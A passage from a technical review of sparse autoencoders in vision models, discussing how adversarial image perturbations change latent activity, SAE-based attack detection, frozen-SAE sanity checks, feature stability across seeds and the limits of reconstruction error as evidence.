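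|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.12 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.28 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.23 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.39 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.79 |

All the counts are above 32, the largest k in their Top-K SAEs, so they must come from the SAEs with an L1 penalty. (An earlier version of the paper exaggerated the differences in a graph because of a plotting bug, which Gorton and Lewis corrected in September 2025.)

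The increase at the last stage under PGD is far too large to be sampling noise. The published standard errors imply that the standard deviation of the counts across images is about 22 for clean images and 36 under PGD. With a gap of 225, the two distributions barely overlap.

The evidence from the early layers is less convincing. FGSM raises the count more than PGD at the first convolution, although it is the weaker attack. FGSM changes every colour value by the full permitted amount, whereas PGD can change some by less, so the early increase may be a response to visual noise. Counts for random noise would settle this, but Gorton and Lewis don't report any.

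The interpretation of the last-stage results depends on how often FGSM succeeded, which the paper does not report. If FGSM fooled the network on most images while activating only two more latents, then an attack can succeed without activating many more features, and the 225 additional latents under PGD would be a side effect of continuing to raise the loss after the predicted label had changed. If FGSM mostly failed, its low count is what the interference explanation predicts.

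### Interference or an unfamiliar input

Longer activation vectors could produce the same increase. A latent in a ReLU SAE becomes active when its input exceeds a threshold set by its bias. If the threshold is 1 and a clean image gives an input of 0.8, the latent stays off. Making the whole vector 1.5 times as long raises the input to 1.2 and switches the latent on, even though the features are present in the same proportions. Standardising the activations for each network, as Gorton and Lewis did, does not remove a difference in length between clean and attacked images. Rescaling each attacked vector to the length of its clean counterpart before encoding would test this explanation.

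The encoder may also respond badly to new combinations of features. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studied such combinations using known latent variables. In its example, the training data contains variables 1 and 2 together and variables 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3 together. SAEs failed to recover the variables under superposition, but sparse coding succeeded. Sparse coding searches for the best sparse code for each input instead of using a trained encoder.

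One could apply the same method to the ResNet by keeping the SAE's decoder, searching for a sparse code for each clean and attacked vector, and counting how many latents each vector needs to reach the same FVU. If attacked vectors need no more latents than clean ones, the encoder caused the increase. If they need more, the attack has made the activations harder to describe with this dictionary, either by activating more features or by adding something the dictionary lacks.

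One can directly test whether the additional latents matter by subtracting their contribution from the attacked activation and running the rest of the network on the result. If the network predicts the correct label again, the attack depended on those directions. Removing an equally large random part of the activation should have less effect.

A comparison with robust networks would help too. Gorton and Lewis found in their toy models that attacks activated many interfering features in a standard network, while a robust network showed similarly sparse activity on clean and attacked inputs. They had robust ResNets and SAEs for them, but published only one set of counts without saying which network it describes.

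### Attacked images in CLIP

Stevinson and colleagues attacked a CLIP ViT-B/32 in an appendix they describe as preliminary. They used perturbations of size 0.02, about 5/255, and kept 10,000 pairs of a clean image and a successfully attacked copy. The SAEs came from *Prisma* (2025), an open-source toolkit for interpreting image and video models, and had 49,152 latents, 64 times the width of the residual stream.

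To check that these SAEs still work on attacked images, Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and measured classification accuracy:

| Input | Without SAE | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

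The attack almost always still works after reconstruction, so the SAEs appear to preserve most of the changes that cause the wrong label. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the slight recovery on attacked images may come from the SAE filtering out some of the adversarial noise. But at layer 11, reconstruction also breaks 14% of the predictions on clean images. An error that large could push some attacked images back across the decision boundary by chance. Adding random errors of the same length to the attacked activations would show how many images recover this way.

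The check is also weaker at early layers if the SAE replaces only the CLS token, because it leaves the attacked patch tokens unchanged and attention in later layers can carry their information back to CLS.

Stevinson and colleagues say the test checks both accuracy and reconstruction, but their table contains only accuracies. A reconstruction can preserve the model's wrong label and still have a high FVU, so the table does not show whether attacked activations are harder to reconstruct.

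They also compared the number of active latents, the overlap between active sets, the Jaccard similarity and the mean activation, using activation thresholds of 0.1 and 0.001. These results appear only as graphs. The type of SAE matters when repeating this analysis, because *Prisma* includes Top-K SAEs for CLS tokens that have exactly 64 active latents at every layer, and a threshold can only lower that count. The share of live latents also varies from 5.5% at layer 2 to 98% at layer 11, so the same overlap can mean different things at different depths.

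### Turnover without a change in error

Changes in which latents are active can reveal attacks that barely affect the reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) trained Top-K SAEs with k = 64 and 32,768 latents at several places in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. The mean squared error was nearly the same for clean and attacked images, but different latents were active.

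The detection method scores each latent by how much more active it is on attacked images than on clean ones, and selects the top 256. For a new image, it counts how many of these are active per token and flags the image if the count exceeds a limit that 98% of clean images stay below. The method caught 95% of images altered by M-Attack on one collection of photographs, using an SAE at the layer that passes image information to the language model.

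When the researchers selected the latents using a different attack, SSA-CWA, the same SAE detected only 35% of the M-Attack images. An SAE at the first vision block still detected 91%. Different attacks apparently leave more similar traces in early layers, where the network represents edges and textures, than in later ones.

This result seems inconsistent with the ResNet counts. If an attack nearly tripled the number of strongly active features, an SAE limited to 64 latents should reconstruct attacked images noticeably worse, as in the example with k = 2. The additional features might be too weak to affect the error, or these attacks, which were designed on other models and transferred to Qwen2.5-VL, might work differently from PGD on a classifier. Measuring both the reconstruction error and the number of features above a threshold on the same attacked images would show which explanation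 is right.

Natural changes in the data can affect the error much more. Chatzoudis and colleagues used this error, the FVU, to decide when to trust their CLIP SAE. At a cutoff that 90% of the reference images (from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) met, no photographs from an aircraft collection passed and only 0.11% from a scene collection did, but 54% of satellite images passed, although the SAE was not trained on any. This may be because the satellite images are small and coarse, like the reference images. A low error therefore does not show that an image resembles the training data. Results also differ between SAEs, and *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that Top-K SAEs reconstructed unfamiliar images well.

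The latents can miss information too. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared two ways of recognising the classes of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A linear classifier on the original activations reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.998, while the best combination of Top-K latents reached 0.897. The classifier had the advantage of training on labels, but the gap is still a reason to compare the raw activations as well, because an attack could alter something that the SAE does not represent.

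### Blur and noise

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* compared a ViT-B/16's sparse codes before and after fine-tuning on Gaussian blur and noise, which are common corruptions rather than worst-case attacks. Fine-tuning on 10,000 strongly blurred images raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but did not help with noise.

The researchers then trained ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on the next-to-last layer of the original and fine-tuned models, with a 32-fold expansion and, for BatchTopK, k = 32. For each model, they measured the cosine similarity between the codes of matching patches in clean and blurred images. The distributions of these similarities were nearly identical before and after fine-tuning. They concluded that fine-tuning had not fundamentally changed the model's sparse representations.

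The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. Each similarity compares two images within one model, so it shows how far blur moves the code, and two models with entirely different features could give the same distribution. The researchers also trained the SAEs on a mixture of clean and corrupted images. This makes the SAEs more reliable on blurred images, but it meant the researchers could not test how a dictionary learned from clean images responds to them. They also did not compare reconstruction error. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether training against PGD would change the sparse codes or how well an SAE reconstructs the activations.

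The choice of layer could also have hidden a difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained Top-K SAEs on several layers of a ViT-B/16 using only clean ImageNet images. They compared each test image's code with the average code of its predicted class. Corrupted images were easier to distinguish from clean ones in earlier layers than in the last. Their SAEs had only 2,048 latents, with k set to 128 or 384, so the codes were much less sparse than those in the fine-tuning study. Even so, measuring code similarity at several layers seems necessary before concluding that fine-tuning left it unchanged.

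### Standard and robust models under the same attack

When PGD attacks a standard and a robust ViT at the same ε, the robust model's latents will probably change less. This smaller change alone is weak evidence of less interference, because adversarial training rewards a model for responding less to perturbations, and FARE's loss rewards this directly.

A more informative comparison matches the size of the change inside the two models. The researcher increases ε for the robust model until the attack shifts its activations by the same fraction of their usual length as a smaller attack does in the standard model. If the standard model still has more newly active latents, the attack affects more dictionary directions in that model, as the interference explanation predicts. If the counts are equal, the robust model responded less at the original ε because its activations moved less. The larger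 perturbation may be visible in the image, so the researcher also needs to test random noise at each model's ε as a control.

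## What good reconstruction does not show

A low reconstruction error does not show that an SAE's latents are the network's own features, that people can understand them, that another training run would find the same ones, or that the network uses them. Researchers often treat it as support for all four claims, but each needs its own test. Most existing tests use language models, and none uses an adversarially trained ViT.

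### SAEs with random parts

If low reconstruction error meant that an SAE had found the network's features, an SAE that cannot learn features should have much higher error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by training SAEs with some weights held at or near random values. In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary's directions stay random and the encoder learns when to use them. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder rows stay random and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, each dictionary direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

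The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model. Probing accuracy measures how well a single latent identifies a concept such as the language of a text, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing score comes from the RAVEL benchmark. An edit might copy latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone.

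| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper concludes that good results on such measures don't suffice to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. It presents this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. It also suggests that SAEs may achieve much of their reconstruction through small adjustments to random directions. One SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved by then.

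Reconstruction distinguishes trained SAEs from frozen ones, while the probing and editing scores mostly do not. The gap is easier to see in the unexplained variance. The soft-frozen SAE explains only 8% less variance than the trained one but leaves 45% more unexplained (0.215 against 0.148), and the strictly frozen SAEs leave about three times as much unexplained as the trained one, or more.

The soft-frozen decoder also has room to learn. Each direction can move until its cosine similarity with its starting direction falls to 0.8, and by then it can have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to that start. By the paper's calculation, a random direction almost never starts within the 0.8 limit of a given feature, which rules out close alignment but not this partial alignment. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31. Explained variance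 then fell to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681, so nearly random directions still did fairly well.

On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, trained and frozen SAEs probably have matching editing scores because none of them edits the model well. An edit that changes nothing fails the first half of the task and succeeds at the second, so it should score about 0.5. Every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53 in these two cases, including one that explained none of the variance.

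For vision, the paper compares only the images that activated SAE latents. The SAEs were either trained on four layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 or had entirely random weights. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 matched clearer concepts, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Without scores, this gives little idea of how a frozen SAE would compare on a ViT.

The paper's synthetic data shows more directly that SAEs with equal reconstruction error can learn different dictionaries. In a version of the data where some features are far more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But Top-K recovered 43% of the true features, while the other types recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

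The frozen-SAE experiments appear to have no published reply, but an earlier result of the same kind drew several responses. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Reconstruction and automated interpretability scores were broadly similar to those for SAEs on trained models. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings".

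Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* blamed the automated scores, because even a random network has latents that respond to one particular word, and these are the easiest for an automated system to describe. The thread also quotes a similar control that Anthropic ran in 2023, in which researchers could make little sense of the latents that responded to anything other than a single word. These replies defend SAEs against the interpretability result but do not explain the similar reconstruction.

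### What people can recognise

Colin and colleagues tested whether people understand the latents of their six ViTs. For each latent, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. They then clicked where they expected the same feature in a new image. The score compares the heatmap at that point with the rest of the image; 50 is chance and 100 is the maximum. The last column of the table shows how many latents reappeared in a second SAE trained with another seed.

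| Model | R² | Localisation score | Latents found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 0.7147 | 80.3 | 64.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.7152 | 86.0 | 80.4% |
| CLIP | 0.7257 | 79.7 | 50.1% |
| DINOv2 | 0.8019 | 71.0 | 83.7% |
| DINOv3 | 0.8211 | 79.6 | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 0.8963 | 71.4 | 76.6% |

The SAEs for ViT-S and ViT-B reconstruct their activations equally well, but people located ViT-B's features better by 5.7 points. The comparison is imperfect because k = 38 is about 10% of ViT-S's coordinates and 5% of ViT-B's, and the ViT-S SAE has half as many latents. The gap also depends on the task, since when participants described features in words, their descriptions fitted the images about equally well for both models (0.274 and 0.273 on a similarity scale).

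SigLIP is a clearer example, with by far the highest R² and almost the lowest localisation score. Across the six models, better reconstruction went with worse localisation (a rank correlation of −0.77), although six models are too few to be confident of the trend. Localisation was better for models whose features were active in small regions of the image (a correlation of 0.91). Reconstruction error does not measure where in an image a latent is active.

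The design of such a study can favour one model. In an older test, participants see images that activate a feature strongly and weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the feature. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT-B/32, because they could rule out the wrong answer. Using these baselines instead of 50% reversed the original ranking, putting the ViT ahead of the ResNet.

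Researchers cannot safely rely on their own impressions of what a feature represents. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but were worst at locating them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes a DINOv2 latent that was active on pictures of Brazil. It could easily have been mistaken for a "Brazil" feature, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps.

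### Agreement between training runs

Colin and colleagues counted a latent as reappearing if its cosine similarity to some latent in the second SAE exceeded 0.5. The SAEs for CLIP and ViT-B have almost the same R², but half of CLIP's latents reappeared, compared with four fifths of ViT-B's. The threshold is far above chance, since the best match among 7,680 random directions in 768 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.14. It is still loose, because two directions with a similarity of 0.5 are 60° apart.

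Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They paired each latent with exactly one latent in the other SAE and required both the encoder rows and the decoder directions to have a similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents on the small language model Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B. Because the rules differ, these figures do not show that SAEs are less stable on language models than on ViTs.

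Top-K SAEs trained from different seeds agreed less on their latents than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Adding latents or raising k also reduced agreement, although both lower the reconstruction error on the same activations. Longer training increased agreement. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE. Some of these had clear meanings, so a single run misses features that people could understand. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activation space but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

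The error also settles long before the dictionary does. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The error levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement between Top-K dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to an average best-match similarity of 0.73. Random dictionaries would have given about 0.30 in such a small space.

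*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting this random baseline with every agreement score. In some short training runs, reconstruction error seemed to have converged while agreement was within 1.5% of the baseline. The narrow spread of errors across Elimadi's GPT-2 seeds therefore does not show that those runs learned the same latents.

### Replacing activations and removing latents

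Splicing runs the later layers on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, to test whether the SAE has kept the information those layers use. The FVU can be a very poor predictor of the accuracy lost. If the information that separates the classes accounts for 1% of the variance and the SAE drops exactly that part, the FVU is 0.01 but accuracy falls to chance. An SAE can also have a high FVU and lose no accuracy, if it drops only variance that does not affect the network's output.

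Splicing tests all the latents together, so it gives little evidence about any one of them. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that SAEs trained end to end, meaning on the network's final output, had prediction losses similar to other SAEs' when spliced in. But they scored notably lower on several tests of individual latents, including RAVEL.

To test a single latent, researchers change its value and watch the output. Setting it to zero is called ablation. Stevens and colleagues encode the activation, change the chosen latents, decode the result and then add back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct:

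$$x' = \hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x})$$

Here x̂ is the ordinary reconstruction and x̂′ the one with changed latents. If the only change is to set latent j to zero, this simplifies to

$$x' = x - z_j d_j$$

where z_j is the latent's original value and d_j its decoder direction. Adding back the error keeps the SAE's mistakes out of the result. Take the activation (3, 1) and an SAE that reconstructs it as (3, 0) with a single latent. Ablating that latent without the correction gives (0, 0), which removes the second coordinate as well. With the correction, the result is (0, 1), and any change in the output comes from the latent alone. In a Top-K SAE, the researcher has to make the change after the TopK step, or another latent will take the removed one's place.

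Stevens and colleagues applied this method to CLIP and DINOv2 ViTs, using ReLU SAEs. Changing latents for a bird's markings changed the predicted species in the expected way. In a segmentation task, they suppressed concepts such as "sand" or "grass" while leaving the rest of the scene intact. These interventions are much better evidence that a network uses a latent than reconstruction error or the latent's most activating images.

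Even if ablating a latent changes the output, this does not show that the latent is the unit in which the network computes. Removing any direction that overlaps with one the network uses will affect the output, and the soft-frozen SAE edited Gemma-2-2B as well as the trained one did. A useful control repeats the ablation with latents from a frozen SAE, scaled so that the removed vector has the same length. If the trained latents are the network's units, ablating them should have a larger or more specific effect.

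### Benchmarks and the case for reconstruction

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. It found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably make an SAE more useful in practice. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than other types but did best on five of the eight measures at L0 values between 40 and 200. Their advantage grew with width.

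In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) disputes some of the measures behind this finding. Two of the five, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), test how removing the latents most closely linked to one concept affects classifiers for that concept and others. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, so they favoured less-trained SAEs. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features of synthetic data, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

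Chanin recommends using neither measure. Without them, the case for Matryoshka SAEs rests on three of SAEBench's eight measures instead of five: RAVEL, probing and a measure of whether specific latents encode part of what a general latent should. The SAEBench finding still holds, but with less support.

The same audit gives a reason to measure reconstruction error. Chanin trained four closely related Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each and tested 34 measures on them. Only seven reliably distinguished the four variants, and four of those were reconstruction measures. In the frozen-SAE experiments, reconstruction also separated trained from frozen SAEs more consistently than probing or editing did. Trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but were significantly better at probing in only 21 and at editing in 20.

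There is some evidence that reconstruction is a precise measure that also tracks the quality of the features. In an appendix, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports results for eight SAEs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data. A Matryoshka SAE with k = 20 explained the least variance (0.773) and matched the true features worst (average similarity 0.309). A Top-K SAE with k = 100 explained the most variance (0.947) and matched the features best (0.825). The two rankings are almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This relationship does not always hold, as shown by the synthetic data on which all four SAE types explained 71% of the variance.

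All of these comparisons test different SAEs on the same activations, so a lower error is reasonable evidence of a better SAE. But a standard model and a robust one produce different activations, so a lower error on one may reflect its activations rather than a better SAE.

Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs, which seems right for robust models too. If an SAE leaves 60% of the variance unexplained, conclusions drawn from its latents don't account for most of the activation. If one model's SAE leaves 20% unexplained and the other's leaves 40%, a feature that seems missing from the second model may be in the part its SAE failed to reconstruct.

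### Tests for claims about a robust model

Researchers would need frozen-decoder SAEs for both models before they could claim that an SAE fits the robust model better because it has found cleaner features. Suppose the trained SAEs have an FVU of 0.29 on the standard model and 0.25 on the robust one. If the frozen SAEs have 0.58 and 0.50, learning the directions halves the error in both cases, and random directions already produce the same relative gap. If both frozen SAEs have 0.58, the gap comes from the learned directions. Researchers would still need the spectrum-matched controls to check that the gap isn't just due to variance being more concentrated in the robust model's activations.

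Showing that the robust model's features are easier to understand requires a human study with the same images, k and width for both models. Colin and colleagues' clicking task is suitable if it is run both with and without its synthetic image, to show how much the image matters. Features of robust models are easier to visualise, so the image could be a better hint for the robust model even if that model's latents are no more coherent.

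Testing whether adversarial training removed or added features requires several SAE seeds for each model, because two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different latents. Suppose 50% of the latents in a CLIP SAE have a match in a second SAE trained on CLIP, and 40% have a match in an SAE trained on CLIP's robust FARE version. The effect of adversarial training would then be closer to ten percentage points than to the 60% of latents with no match in the FARE SAE. Separately trained models have unrelated directions, so researchers could match their latents by the images that activate them.

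Low reconstruction error does not show that a robust model relies on fewer features. Among Elimadi's robust GPT-2 models, lower error did not go with a smaller circuit. To support the claim, researchers would need to ablate latents. They could rank each model's latents by their effect on the correct class, keep only the top 10, 20, 40 and so on, and plot the share of the model's own clean accuracy that remains. They should add the SAE's error back only as a separate check, since the error alone may contain enough information to classify the image.
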